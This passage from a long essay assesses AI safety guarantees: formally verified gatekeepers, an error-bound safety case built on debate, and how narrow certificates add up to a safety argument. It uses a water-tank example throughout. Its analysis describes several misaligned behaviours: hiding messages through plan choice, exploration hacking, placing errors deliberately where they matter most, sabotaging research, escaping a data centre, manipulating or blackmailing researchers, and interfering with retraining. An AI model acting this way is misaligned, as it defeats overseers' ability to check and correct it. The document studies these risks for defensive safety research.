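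Suppose the tank's sensor now reports once a minute, with an error of up to 3, and the agent decides when to buy cheap electricity for pumping. Every minute it may ask to keep the valve open. The gatekeeper needs proof that the tank will stay safe even if all the agent's later decisions are bad. The level may be 3 above the reading, and it can rise by 2 before the next report and by 10 more while the valve closes. The request is therefore provably safe if the reading is at most 85. Above that, the gatekeeper refuses and a simple backup controller shuts the valve.

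Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, points out that this arrangement avoids long-range proofs. The verifier only has to show that the backup controller can still rescue the tank after the agent's next step, not that the agent's plan is safe for a year. This helps when a safe fallback exists, but there may not be one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Closing the tank's inlet valve could likewise leave the town short of water during a fire.

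A certificate for each plan doesn't stop an agent from sending messages through its choice of plan. An hour of minute-by-minute decisions allows up to 2<sup>60</sup> schedules, so the choice among safe ones could carry up to 60 bits of hidden information to anybody watching the valve. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. For example, the utility might ask for the cheapest safe schedule, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The agent could then only give that schedule or decline, which conveys at most one bit. However, it would have to prove that every other schedule is unsafe, costs more or loses the tie-break.

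Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows. At the tank, it could compare the rise in the readings with the flow measured by a meter on the inlet. This would reveal a sensor whose error was growing, but not one that had always read 3 too low, because its readings would rise at the right speed. The utility would need a second sensor to detect that constant error. One critic of the framework has said that such monitoring would be pointless for anybody who believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but this guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and a monitor is a sensible way to check whether it is.

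### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson begins one of the most detailed critiques with the difference between symbols and things. A verification tool called PropCheck helped to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but it did not guarantee the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut failures from about 50 to about 40 in every 100 missions. Dickson concludes that strong proofs about physical behaviour are out of reach, and that at best people will get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

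Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 45. She gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers represented the contact between the soft rubber and the ball with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most humans. The example supports her point that crude models can be useful, but she acknowledges that nobody had proved how far the springs could differ from the real contact.

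The tank example supports Ammann's reply. The model of the tank leaves out turbulence, temperature and the water the town draws off, but a claim about overflow still holds without them. Dickson's broad statement that there will be no physical guarantees is therefore too strong for simple engineered systems if "guarantee" means one that depends on stated and measurable assumptions, though he is right if it means certainty about the tank itself.

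Biology is harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, an AI system that verifies whether the risk from making a given DNA sequence stays below a set bound. Dickson objects that predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require simulating a whole body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell of 2 billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need to measure the body. A multi-year effort at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data.

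Ammann answers that to show that a virus can't infect people, it is enough to check every pairing of a viral protein with a human cell-surface protein and find that none would let the virus in. Because this check overapproximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Her argument removes the need to simulate a body, but it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson notes that somebody could also insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. The check would also depend on a reliable list of human surface proteins and reliable predictions of how they bind.

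Omohundro's reply concedes more and is stronger as a result. He says that he and Tegmark never meant for a DNA synthesizer to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesizer would come with a proof that it makes nothing else. The world model then only has to describe the synthesizer, because the board handles the biology. Dickson's objection still succeeds against the more ambitious proposal of a verified risk bound for any sequence.

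The two sides almost agree about guarantees that depend on human behavior. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead, when the reader might post it on social media or put it in a speech. Ammann says she doesn't consider the framework promising for safe chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Large groups are easier to predict, so a utility may be able to put reliable limits on a town's demand for water without being able to predict what its night operator will do.

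Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to work for all of them. At the tank, a cautious model lets the operator do anything, including hold the inlet valve open by hand, and no proof of safety exists in that model. The utility could assume that the operator never does this, which nobody can verify, or it could install an interlock that physically prevents it. The interlock makes the proof possible because the claim no longer depends on what the operator does. The framework handles persuasion similarly, by limiting what the AI system can send to people.

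Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. Even if they are right, an assessor may not have access to such a model, because a powerful system's knowledge of, for example, how operators respond to messages might be spread across billions of parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both interpretable and highly accurate, and a weaker assessor needs an interpretable one.

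Ammann also sets an upper limit on capability. She aims the framework at systems that are too dangerous to deal with directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by thought alone. A system beyond that limit might act through a mechanism that is missing from everyone's model.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used automated testing tool Hypothesis, raises a different objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio. But a developer who offers a world model, a specification and a proof still has to convince him that the model matches the world, so, he says, "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather the developer spent the time on *threat modelling*, listing what could go wrong and arguing about why it would or wouldn't.

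He is right that the difficulty moves, but in the tank example this helps because the world model is much simpler than the agent. Before the proof, the utility had to ask whether an agent that programs better than anyone on its staff would ever write a bad update. Now it has a few questions about inflow, closing time and sensor error, which an engineer can investigate with a stopwatch and a measuring rod.

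Dalrymple and colleagues make the same comparison with chess, whose rules are far simpler than any program that plays it well. They leave it as an empirical question whether the world model is simpler than the AI system in a given domain. It probably is for many machines and most software. But a general-purpose assistant's actions include advising people, so a world model would have to include those people and could easily be more complicated than the assistant. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is strongest in this case, because the proof would leave the assessor with a harder problem than the one it solved.

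Ammann and her co-authors reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that they at least write theirs down where outsiders can challenge them. This helps an assessor, but it doesn't make the beliefs more accurate, and an impressive proof may draw attention away from them. Threat modelling is also less of an alternative to proof than Hatfield-Dodds implies, because an engineer would use it to think of the misreading sensor in the first place. But the proof shows that the controller handles every case within the model, which a list of threats can't do.

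His objection that a large network has far too many weights to reason about is weaker against a gatekeeper. Omohundro agrees that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical, and says this is why he and Tegmark require a proof for each output.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a real machine matches the one described in the proof. A synthesizer might have a defective chip or a hidden back door, and a customer can't see what is running at the other end of an internet connection. Proofs of inference have since partly addressed the second problem. For physical machines, Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. As Dickson says, somebody would still have to keep inspecting the hardware.

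Dickson and Omohundro still disagree about timing. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but not soon enough with models and specifications, where most of the difficulty lies. Omohundro thinks AI systems with strong mathematical skills will soon make verified software widely available. Progress on proofs has so far supported Omohundro. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, reports results on a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models wrote programs with accepted proofs for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, another proof assistant. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so these results do not test Dickson's point about models and specifications.

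### Checking a model that an AI helped to write

If AI systems also write the world models and specifications, a weaker assessor has to be able to check them. A program can check a proof, but no comparable check exists for whether a model matches the world or a specification expresses what people want. A computer can confirm that a specification is well formed and consistent, but a specification that let the tank run dry could pass both checks.

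Suppose the agent writes a world model of the tank that is more detailed than the engineer's. One of its 300 assumptions is that the town always draws at least 0.4 cubic metres a minute from the tank. The level then rises by at most 1.6 a minute while the valve closes, or 8 in all, so the proof allows the controller to wait until the reading is 89. If a burst main cuts off the town, nobody draws water, and the level could reach 89 + 3 + 10 = 102.

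The engineer has a good chance of catching this, because a proof assistant can list every assumption a theorem depends on. The engineer can read "the town always draws at least 0.4", remember the last burst main and reject the assumption. Checking all 300 this way would be tedious but possible. Omissions are harder to catch. If the roof leaks in a storm and the model has only one way for water to enter, no assumption on the list is about rain. The engineer has to notice what is missing, which is hard for an assessor who knows much less than the model's author.

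Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems also criticize specifications and produce cases on which two candidates disagree. An engineer can easily judge the burst main case once somebody raises it, as with security flaws. But two models from the same AI system may both omit the same case, and comparing them would then not reveal it.

Checking the model against past data can miss errors that matter only near the tank's limit. Under the old controller, the tank may have come close to its limit twice a year, so such an error would hardly show up in the records. An agent that cuts costs by filling the tank as full as the proof allows will come close to the limit every night. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar danger with specifications, which they call Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop doing so once a capable system optimizes against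 it. The more capable the agent, the more accurate the model and the specification have to be, even if the agent has no wish to deceive anyone.

A weaker assessor can therefore check an AI-written model when it is short enough to read, consists of limits on measurable quantities, and describes a system whose boundaries are already well known. An engineer could write such a model by hand, so the AI mainly saves time. For larger models, the assessor relies on the AI that wrote them, which the certificate was supposed to avoid.

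### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has backed its programme with £59 million. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wrote that teams of humans had to audit the world models, in a language that people could understand, because the models would serve as a "root of trust". By its end, the programme was to show a gatekeeper working in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams across the UK were working on applications.

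Dalrymple argued that countries might rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside such safeguards if the safeguards would make the world safe enough within 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. The larger political aim was to persuade governments, through a convincing demonstration, that the safeguards would do both.

In November 2025 ARIA abandoned a large part of the plan, which was to give one organization £18 million to train specialized AI systems for the gatekeeper. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the needed abilities, and that he would probably have turned down every applicant. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical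 toolkit that such models would use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between sites in power grids and water systems.

Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Ammann directs the programme. Her May 2026 thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, gives a second reason for the programme's change of direction: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. It still plans to work later on power grids and other physical systems, using monitors and backup controllers.

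The critics' objections to world models are weakest at the new starting point, although neither of the stated reasons for starting there is that the critics were right. The call for proposals limits its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks made by sending bits through wires. People designed how code behaves on a processor, and in principle they can describe that behaviour completely. A verified firewall could stop an intruder from changing the tank's reading from 95 to 40 on its way to the controller, but it would do nothing about a sensor that reads 3 too low. The call also excludes misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and attacks that trick people, and estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software of this kind but says that it can't replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

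In the new thesis, Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and these are what humans most need to understand and audit. ARIA is funding research on interfaces that would show auditors hidden assumptions and counterexamples, so that a small team could supervise a much larger group of AI agents. The call for proposals says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of proofs but not of specifications and models. The thesis lists how far the programme can rely on AI as an open question, because the answer depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are.

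The cybersecurity call offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" to build and verify security software, and one independent red team to attack it. ARIA's reason for including the red team is that a specification may be incomplete and the threat model may leave out real attacks. Work was due to start on 1 September 2026 in eight-week cycles, with the red team attacking in the seventh week, so the first attacks could not come before mid-October. In September the call was still open, with the next cut-off on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

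The best evidence for the programme's current bet comes from an older project called HACMS, in which the US defence research agency DARPA had attackers try to break into vehicles running formally verified components, including seL4. The attackers failed to break into those components, even on a helicopter that carries a crew. HACMS is good evidence that proofs can keep intruders out of software that human experts have specified carefully. It did not test whether people can audit a specification or world model written by an AI system that knows more than they do.

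## A safety case that claims only a bounded error rate

A company that can't audit a world model could instead make a statistical claim about its AI system's outputs. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, works out a safety case of this kind. It replaces the usual claim that the system is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues the goals its developers intended, with the claim that at most a fraction ε of the system's outputs are wrong. The safety case then doesn't have to establish what the system's goals are, as long as wrong outputs are rare and a few of them can't do much damage.

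### An AI researcher in two copies

Developers would use two copies of the system for research inside an AI company. One copy, the oracle, discusses ideas with them but cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors the conversations. The other copy is an agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run experiments for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre.

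A typical question is how an AI tool that operates a computer should decide which parts of its earlier work to keep in memory. The team expects such tasks to take a person 5 to 15 days. It excludes questions that involve value judgements, because it wants questions on which people make fewer systematic mistakes. Developers could ask whether a change makes a model more accurate, for example, but not whether releasing the model would be right.

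The main argument covers only the agent. The oracle needs a separate argument because it poses different dangers. It might manipulate or blackmail researchers, or they might rely on it too much. The company would also have to show that the two copies are no more dangerous together than apart.

An assessor could in principle measure ε directly with 459 random checks, as with the contract clauses. But if each check took ten days of redoing the work, the checks would take one person about 20 years, and they would work only for questions that people can answer. The team therefore derives the error rate from an argument about how the company trained the system.

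### The four claims and who could check them

**Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.** The company trains the system by having two AI debaters argue about its answers. The claim is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by playing differently. The team wants a proof, which a mathematician could check, that debaters can play this way with a practical amount of computing power. It also wants training records, which an outside engineer could read, showing that rewards have levelled off.

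Neither kind of evidence shows that the debaters have found the best way to play. A debater might avoid a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it, and its rewards would still level off. This is called exploration hacking. For instance, a debater might never point out a certain kind of flaw, to keep people from learning about it. The company needs an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up substantial rewards, but the team says nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. One of the team's ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. An assessor could run this test without following the debates, but the test would miss a strategy that the other debater also avoids during the extra training.

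**A system that plays the game well is rarely wrong.** The team can't compare answers with the truth, so it compares debate with an imaginary procedure called M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge decide every branch. Nobody could run M in practice. A debate follows only one branch, but strong debaters choose it well, just as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is better. The company has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

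For the comparison with M, the team was counting on prover-estimator debate, which had not yet appeared. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published a theorem that bounds the system's error rate under two conditions. The prover must be able to answer every subquestion its argument raises, and the argument must be stable. For an argument with five levels and a stability factor of 4, the theorem guarantees an error rate below 1 per cent only if each condition fails for no more than about one question in two million. A system might do as well without meeting these conditions, but the assessor could not then rely on the theorem.

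The prover's average payoff should show whether training has succeeded, but it would be hard to measure precisely enough. The theorem's payoff limits for a prover that is always right and one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time differ by only about 2.4 millionths. If payoffs typically varied by 0.1 from one debate to the next, the company would need to average over more than a billion debates to detect the difference.

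Nobody has proved that M's answers are mostly true. A dishonest prover could use "safe" to mean "passed the tests" in one subclaim and "harmless" in another, and a judge who sees only one of them would not notice. The judges are AI simulations of people, so the company also has to show that people judge well and that the simulations copy them faithfully. The team suggests trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where the answers are known, but concedes that the results may not carry over to other subjects. It left the evidence for stability blank.

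**The error rate stays low while the system is in use.** New kinds of question might increase the error rate, and a system that behaved well only to get through training might change its behaviour. The company therefore continues to hold debates about the system's answers and actions, and regularly retrains it with the same rewards. This is the easiest claim for a weaker assessor to check, since an auditor can confirm from records that retraining happens on schedule and reaches every copy, although retraining can correct only the mistakes that the debates expose.

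**A few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.** The team considers three dangers: the agent could produce false research, hide malicious code in its output, or escape from the data centre. It works through only the first. It argues that effective sabotage would require at least Z bad actions, and that the agent's error rate is too low for it to take that many in a single run. A separately trained checker also debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate doesn't help against errors that the judges share.

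Security engineers could assess much of this claim without understanding the agent, because it concerns what the agent can reach and what leaves the data centre. The claim also depends on the data centre isolating the agent and on staff following the rules, which the team suggests outsiders verify regularly.

### What "low-stakes" means

The argument requires a *low-stakes* deployment, in which no small number of decisions can do much damage. Paul Christiano gave the definition that the team uses, which has three quantities:

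- ρ is the most harm that any single decision can do, assuming that the system decides well from then on. (In prover-estimator debate, ρ stood for the stability of an argument.)
- k is the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. The system makes decision number t + k only after learning from everything up to decision number t.
- T is the total number of decisions.

*Regret* is the total value lost compared with using an aligned system. A system that never learned could lose as much as ρT. If retraining makes the loss on each decision shrink in proportion to 1/√t, the total loss grows only in proportion to √T. For example, the sum of 1/√t over 10,000 decisions is about 200. With a perfect training signal, the regret would then be ρk√T, up to a constant factor. A deployment is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything that could be lost.

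Debate doesn't give a perfect signal. If it leaves a fraction ε of decisions wrong, the team adds a second term, ρεT. Suppose the water utility's agent decides when to run the pumps, a bad decision wastes at most £50 of electricity, the utility retrains the agent after every ten decisions, and ε is 1 per cent. Ignoring constant factors, the limits are:

| Decisions | Loss while learning (ρk√T) | Loss from remaining errors (ρεT) | Total per decision |
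|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £50,000 | £5,000 | £5.50 |
| 1 million | £500,000 | £500,000 | £1.00 |
| 100 million | £5 million | £50 million | £0.55 |

The loss from learning fades as the agent runs, but the loss from errors stays at 50p per decision. A 1 per cent error rate allows 100 bad decisions in 10,000. At £50 each, they cost £5,000, which the utility can budget for.

Now suppose that one of the agent's decisions could flood the town. The error rate is the same and the arithmetic still holds, but ρ is now the damage from a flood. The limit of 100 bad decisions becomes useless, because even one could cause a flood, and retraining the agent afterwards won't undo the damage. The utility can reduce ρ by restricting what the agent can do, as it did with the two added lines of code that close the valve at 90.

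The square-root limit is also partly unproven. Learning theorists have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms settle on good behaviour, but nobody has proved this for neural networks, as Resolution points out. Resolution is a nonprofit that Irving and Pfau left UK AISI to found in 2026 with several other researchers.

### Where the errors fall

A limit on the number of errors doesn't limit which decisions the agent gets wrong. Suppose only 5 of the agent's 10,000 decisions could do serious harm. If the 100 errors fall at random, there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least one of those five decisions is wrong. If the agent can choose where to make its errors, it can get all five wrong and still be right 99.95 per cent of the time, far better than the safety case requires.

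The same problem affects the team's argument about sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions per run, so 10,000 actions make 50 runs. Suppose also that sabotaging a paper takes 10 bad actions. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the agent averages two errors per run. If the errors are independent, the chance that a run contains 10 or more is about 1 in 25,000. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 40 runs and took 10 bad actions in each of the other 10 would have the same error rate, and it could sabotage one paper in five.

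The expected number of errors is enough to show that the agent can't take Z bad actions in one run only if the errors are independent or the limit of 1 per cent applies to every run separately. The team calls this step straightforward, but the claim about training establishes only an average. The team assumes the worst about how much harm each error does, but an assessor also has to assume the worst about how the errors cluster.

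What counts as one output also matters. If the 1 per cent error rate applies to each of 200 steps in a piece of research and errors are independent, about 87 per cent of papers will contain at least one error. If it applies to whole papers, one paper in 100 will be wrong. The team lists how to define an action as an open question.

The team hopes that the errors people miss are mostly unimportant. That is plausible for honest mistakes, since judges probably check important matters more carefully. But a system with harmful goals would look for important errors that judges miss. So, as with trained verifiers, whether an average error rate is good enough depends on the system's goals.

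One proposal from UK AISI's alignment team deals with judges' errors in the worst case. It assumes that people are wrong about some unknown fraction ε of the questions put to them. The protocol then tests whether an opponent who chose which questions they got wrong could reverse the conclusion and, if so, returns "uncertain". As with the contract clauses, the conclusion that most of 100 experiments support a method could pass this test, but the conclusion that nobody tampered with any of them could not. The protocol would therefore be cautious in the right places, but it would often give no answer to the questions that matter most for safety.

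A system can also do harm with an error rate of zero. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau describes a model whose answers are all reasonable but together steer its users in one direction. If a company asked each week for promising research ideas, the model could give 52 good suggestions in a year and never mention the one that would expose its own faults. Pfau's team has considered training a model to choose at random among equally good answers, which would leave it no room to steer. Doing this fully isn't practical for text or code, because there are too many possible answers. The team is instead looking for a training game whose best players give answers that look random to a limited set of tests.

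### Extending the argument to high stakes

The team accepts that deploying the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes, and that two of its four claims then fail, because a single error could be catastrophic and retraining afterward would come too late. The team has two ideas for such systems.

One option is to hold the debates before the agent acts. The agent would propose many possible actions, and the company would train it on these proposals, so a bad proposal would do no harm as long as a debate caught it. Suppose 1 per cent of proposals are bad and the debates miss 1 per cent of those at random. About one proposal in 10,000 would then be both bad and accepted, compared with one in 100 without the debates. But the debates would not give this protection if the agent had learned which bad proposals they miss. The team says this would not completely solve the problem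 of unacceptable outcomes.

The other idea is to reuse the evidence for the claims about training. A method that finds the situations in which a model would behave differently could expose exploration hacking and help developers create training examples that resemble real use. The team adds that if a theorem showed the error rate to be at most ε, people should give significant weight to the possibility that the system is close to fully aligned. That is reasonable if the system reached its low error rate by learning to be honest. But a system that deliberately errs only on important occasions would satisfy the theorem equally well, so an assessor can't use the theorem to distinguish between the two.

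### How the assumptions have fared

Besides low stakes, the safety case depends on exploration guarantees, a debate protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat, and good human input. The team judged that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers would need much better ones before relying on it. The team presented the work mainly as a way to identify missing research.

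The assumption about exploration drew the sharpest reply when the team posted its work on a forum. A commenter imagined an AI system that knows a password people could easily check. Revealing it would earn a high reward, but training reinforces only what the system does. If the password were 12 random letters and digits, a machine making a billion guesses a second would need about 100,000 years to try them all. The commenter concluded that a complete solution to exploration hacking would have to draw out anything the system knows that people could verify, which is nearly as hard as aligning the system in the first place. This is a convincing objection to a complete guarantee, but the commenter thought partial solutions were very achievable for less capable systems, and one might be enough to catch ordinary flaws in research papers. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with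 more training, in which case an assessor would never see the rewards level off.

Although Irving co-authored prover-estimator debate, he was still worried about obfuscated arguments a year later. In June 2026 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "we don't have a good solution to this problem". He also said that current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy breaks down, whereas people can debate for hours. We can therefore learn little from experiments with these models about how superhuman debaters would behave.

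Another commenter worried that debaters could push human judges into unfamiliar questions, which they would answer unreliably. Irving broadly agreed. He hoped for protocols that detect such questions and report uncertainty, but he acknowledged that debate would not be competitive if too many important questions were like this. A company under commercial pressure might then use an AI system that answers them anyway.

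A team member conceded in UK AISI's forum discussion that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the case. The sketch had underemphasized the possibility that the safeguards would fail, for instance if the agent persuaded someone to relax them or interfered with its own retraining. The team member called the low-stakes claim a stopgap because the team ultimately wanted to cover high-stakes systems.

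Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases in general for arguing that a system is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They think safety cases should show that developers made careful decisions throughout the system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate case than to most, because the debate case argues from how the company trains the system before and during use. Their view that organizational safeguards matter more as systems become more capable does apply, since the low-stakes claim depends on what staff do every day. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) tentatively rates debate as the only affordable technique it reviewed that isn't especially vulnerable to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to hide other goals. But it considers debate prone to several other failures, including poor generalization from training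 to new situations.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, evaluated four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI company and found no confirmed instances of research sabotage. This is reassuring about how those models usually behave, but it doesn't show what a model would do on the few occasions when sabotage would matter most, especially if the model could tell those occasions from a test.

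Resolution's plans show that the research is still far from a finished safety case. The organization aims to prove guarantees under assumptions about the training process and to bring practice as close to those assumptions as possible, even if they never hold exactly. It does not aim to prove that neural networks trained by methods such as debate become safe. It also says debate would be useless if its safe equilibria existed but practical training couldn't reach them. An assessor could therefore have a correct theorem about debate and still need separate evidence that the theorem applies to the system the company has trained.

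## Whether narrow claims add up to a safe system

Suppose the water utility has certified everything it can about its AI agent, and every certificate is valid. The utility still needs an argument that leads from the certificates to the conclusion that it is safe to let the agent run the tank. Written out in full, that argument has six premises:

1. The certified claims are true.
2. The assumptions behind the claims hold while the agent is in use.
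3. Together, the claims rule out every hazard on the utility's list.
4. The list contains every hazard that matters.
5. The agent can affect the world only through channels that the claims cover.
6. The utility withholds whatever lacks a valid certificate, and withholding it is safe.

The conclusion follows if all six premises are true. If one is false, the tank may still be safe, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think so. The premises about channels and withholding are assumptions like any other, but they are listed separately because an engineer modeling a tank thinks about valves and sensors and can easily forget that the agent also writes to the staff.

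Certificates directly support only the premise that the claims are true, and they support it well. The other five premises need other evidence.

### When the assumptions are doubtful

Real systems generally deviate from their mathematical models, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) warns that a large deviation invalidates any guarantee derived from the model. The tank's proof assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 3 cubic metres and that the valve closes within 5 minutes. The utility may be fairly sure of both assumptions, but it is much less sure of them than of the proof.

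Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, they point out, the result is really the probability of the disaster *if the expert's argument is sound*. Let X stand for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". The probability that people care about is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

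where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose the utility's proof puts the chance of a flood next year at 10<sup>−9</sup>, one in a billion, if the assumptions hold. Suppose also that there is a 2 per cent chance that they fail during the year, and that a flood then has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The total is

10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002

The total is 0.002, or one chance in 500. That is two million times the one-in-a-billion figure in the proof, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the assumptions. A better proof that cut its figure to one in a trillion would leave the total at 0.002, but a second calibration of the sensor that halved the chance of a failed assumption would also halve the total.

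The 2 and 10 per cent are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if both were ten times too high. The total would then be 2 in 100,000, still 20,000 times the figure in the proof. If the chance of a flood when the assumptions fail stayed at 10 per cent, the utility would have to be 99.999 per cent sure of its assumptions to get the total down to one in a million.

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that estimates a risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the risk is just over one in a million. They suspect that the chance of a flawed argument is higher than one in a thousand. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in top journals, and a paper can be wrong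 without being retracted.

They also describe a safety argument that did have a flaw. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, a safety report considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The report's central analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have had about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one.

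The argument relied on the fact that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the planets and stars that people can see. But people can only exist where their own planet has survived, so they would see much the same thing even if such disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original. The flaw turned out to be harmless, but the people who approved the accelerator did not know that when they approved it.

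Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into a wrong theory, a wrong model and a wrong calculation. A proof checker removes nearly all the wrong calculations. For the tank, the theory is only that water doesn't appear from nowhere, which is hardly in doubt, so most of the remaining risk lies in the model. Their example of a failed model is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics but had left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. A tank model that leaves out a leaking roof has the same defect, and a proof checker would accept every proof based on it.

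A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions. The utility could fit a wide overflow pipe that carries surplus water to a storm drain, whatever the sensor reads or the agent does. If the pipe works 99 times out of 100 when needed, the chance of a flood falls from 0.002 to 0.00002. But if the neglect that let silt build up on the sensor also blocks the pipe in one such case in four, the chance falls only to about 0.0005. Even then, a cheap pipe reduces the risk more than any improvement to the proof would.

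### Do the claims rule out the hazards?

The utility's list of hazards might begin like this:

| Hazard | What rules it out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tank overflows | Every update closes the valve at a reading of 87 or more | A technician lowers the sensor's readings on the agent's advice |
| The tank runs dry during a fire | Every update opens the valve at a reading of 20 or less | 20 cubic metres may not be enough |
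| The tank refills with a worker inside | The worker's padlock holds the valve shut | The worker removes the padlock after a message that the tank is empty |
| An operator acts on a misleading message | Nothing | Anything the operator is able to do |

A claim can be true and relevant to a hazard without ruling it out. If a fire raises the demand for water to 3 cubic metres a minute while the inlet supplies 2, the tank loses 1 cubic metre a minute, so 20 cubic metres last 20 minutes. If the fire brigade needs an hour, the tank must hold at least 60 cubic metres when the fire starts. The sensor may read 3 cubic metres too high, so the valve has to open at a reading of 63, not 20. This ignores the few minutes the valve takes to open. A weaker assessor can do this calculation because it concerns hydrants and pipes and requires no understanding of the agent.

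Because the new rule always keeps the tank more than half full, the tank replaces its water slowly, and stored water gradually loses the chlorine that keeps it safe to drink. The utility has therefore worsened a hazard that was not on its list while dealing with another.

The claim that a list of hazards is complete is a universal claim, and nobody can attach a certificate to it. Engineers listing the hazards of a water tank can consult decades of accident reports, but Feakins and colleagues say it is currently unclear which hazards the developer of a general-purpose AI system should list. They ask, for example, whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or only in a superintelligent system that is scheming, and who decides. A developer who lists only catastrophes will leave out harms such as a chatbot whose flattery reinforces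 its users' biases.

One way to look for omissions is to commission an independent risk case, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were invented to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This history is a reason not to replace safety cases with risk cases, but it gives little reason not to pay somebody to look for hazards that a developer has missed.

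### Channels that no certificate covers

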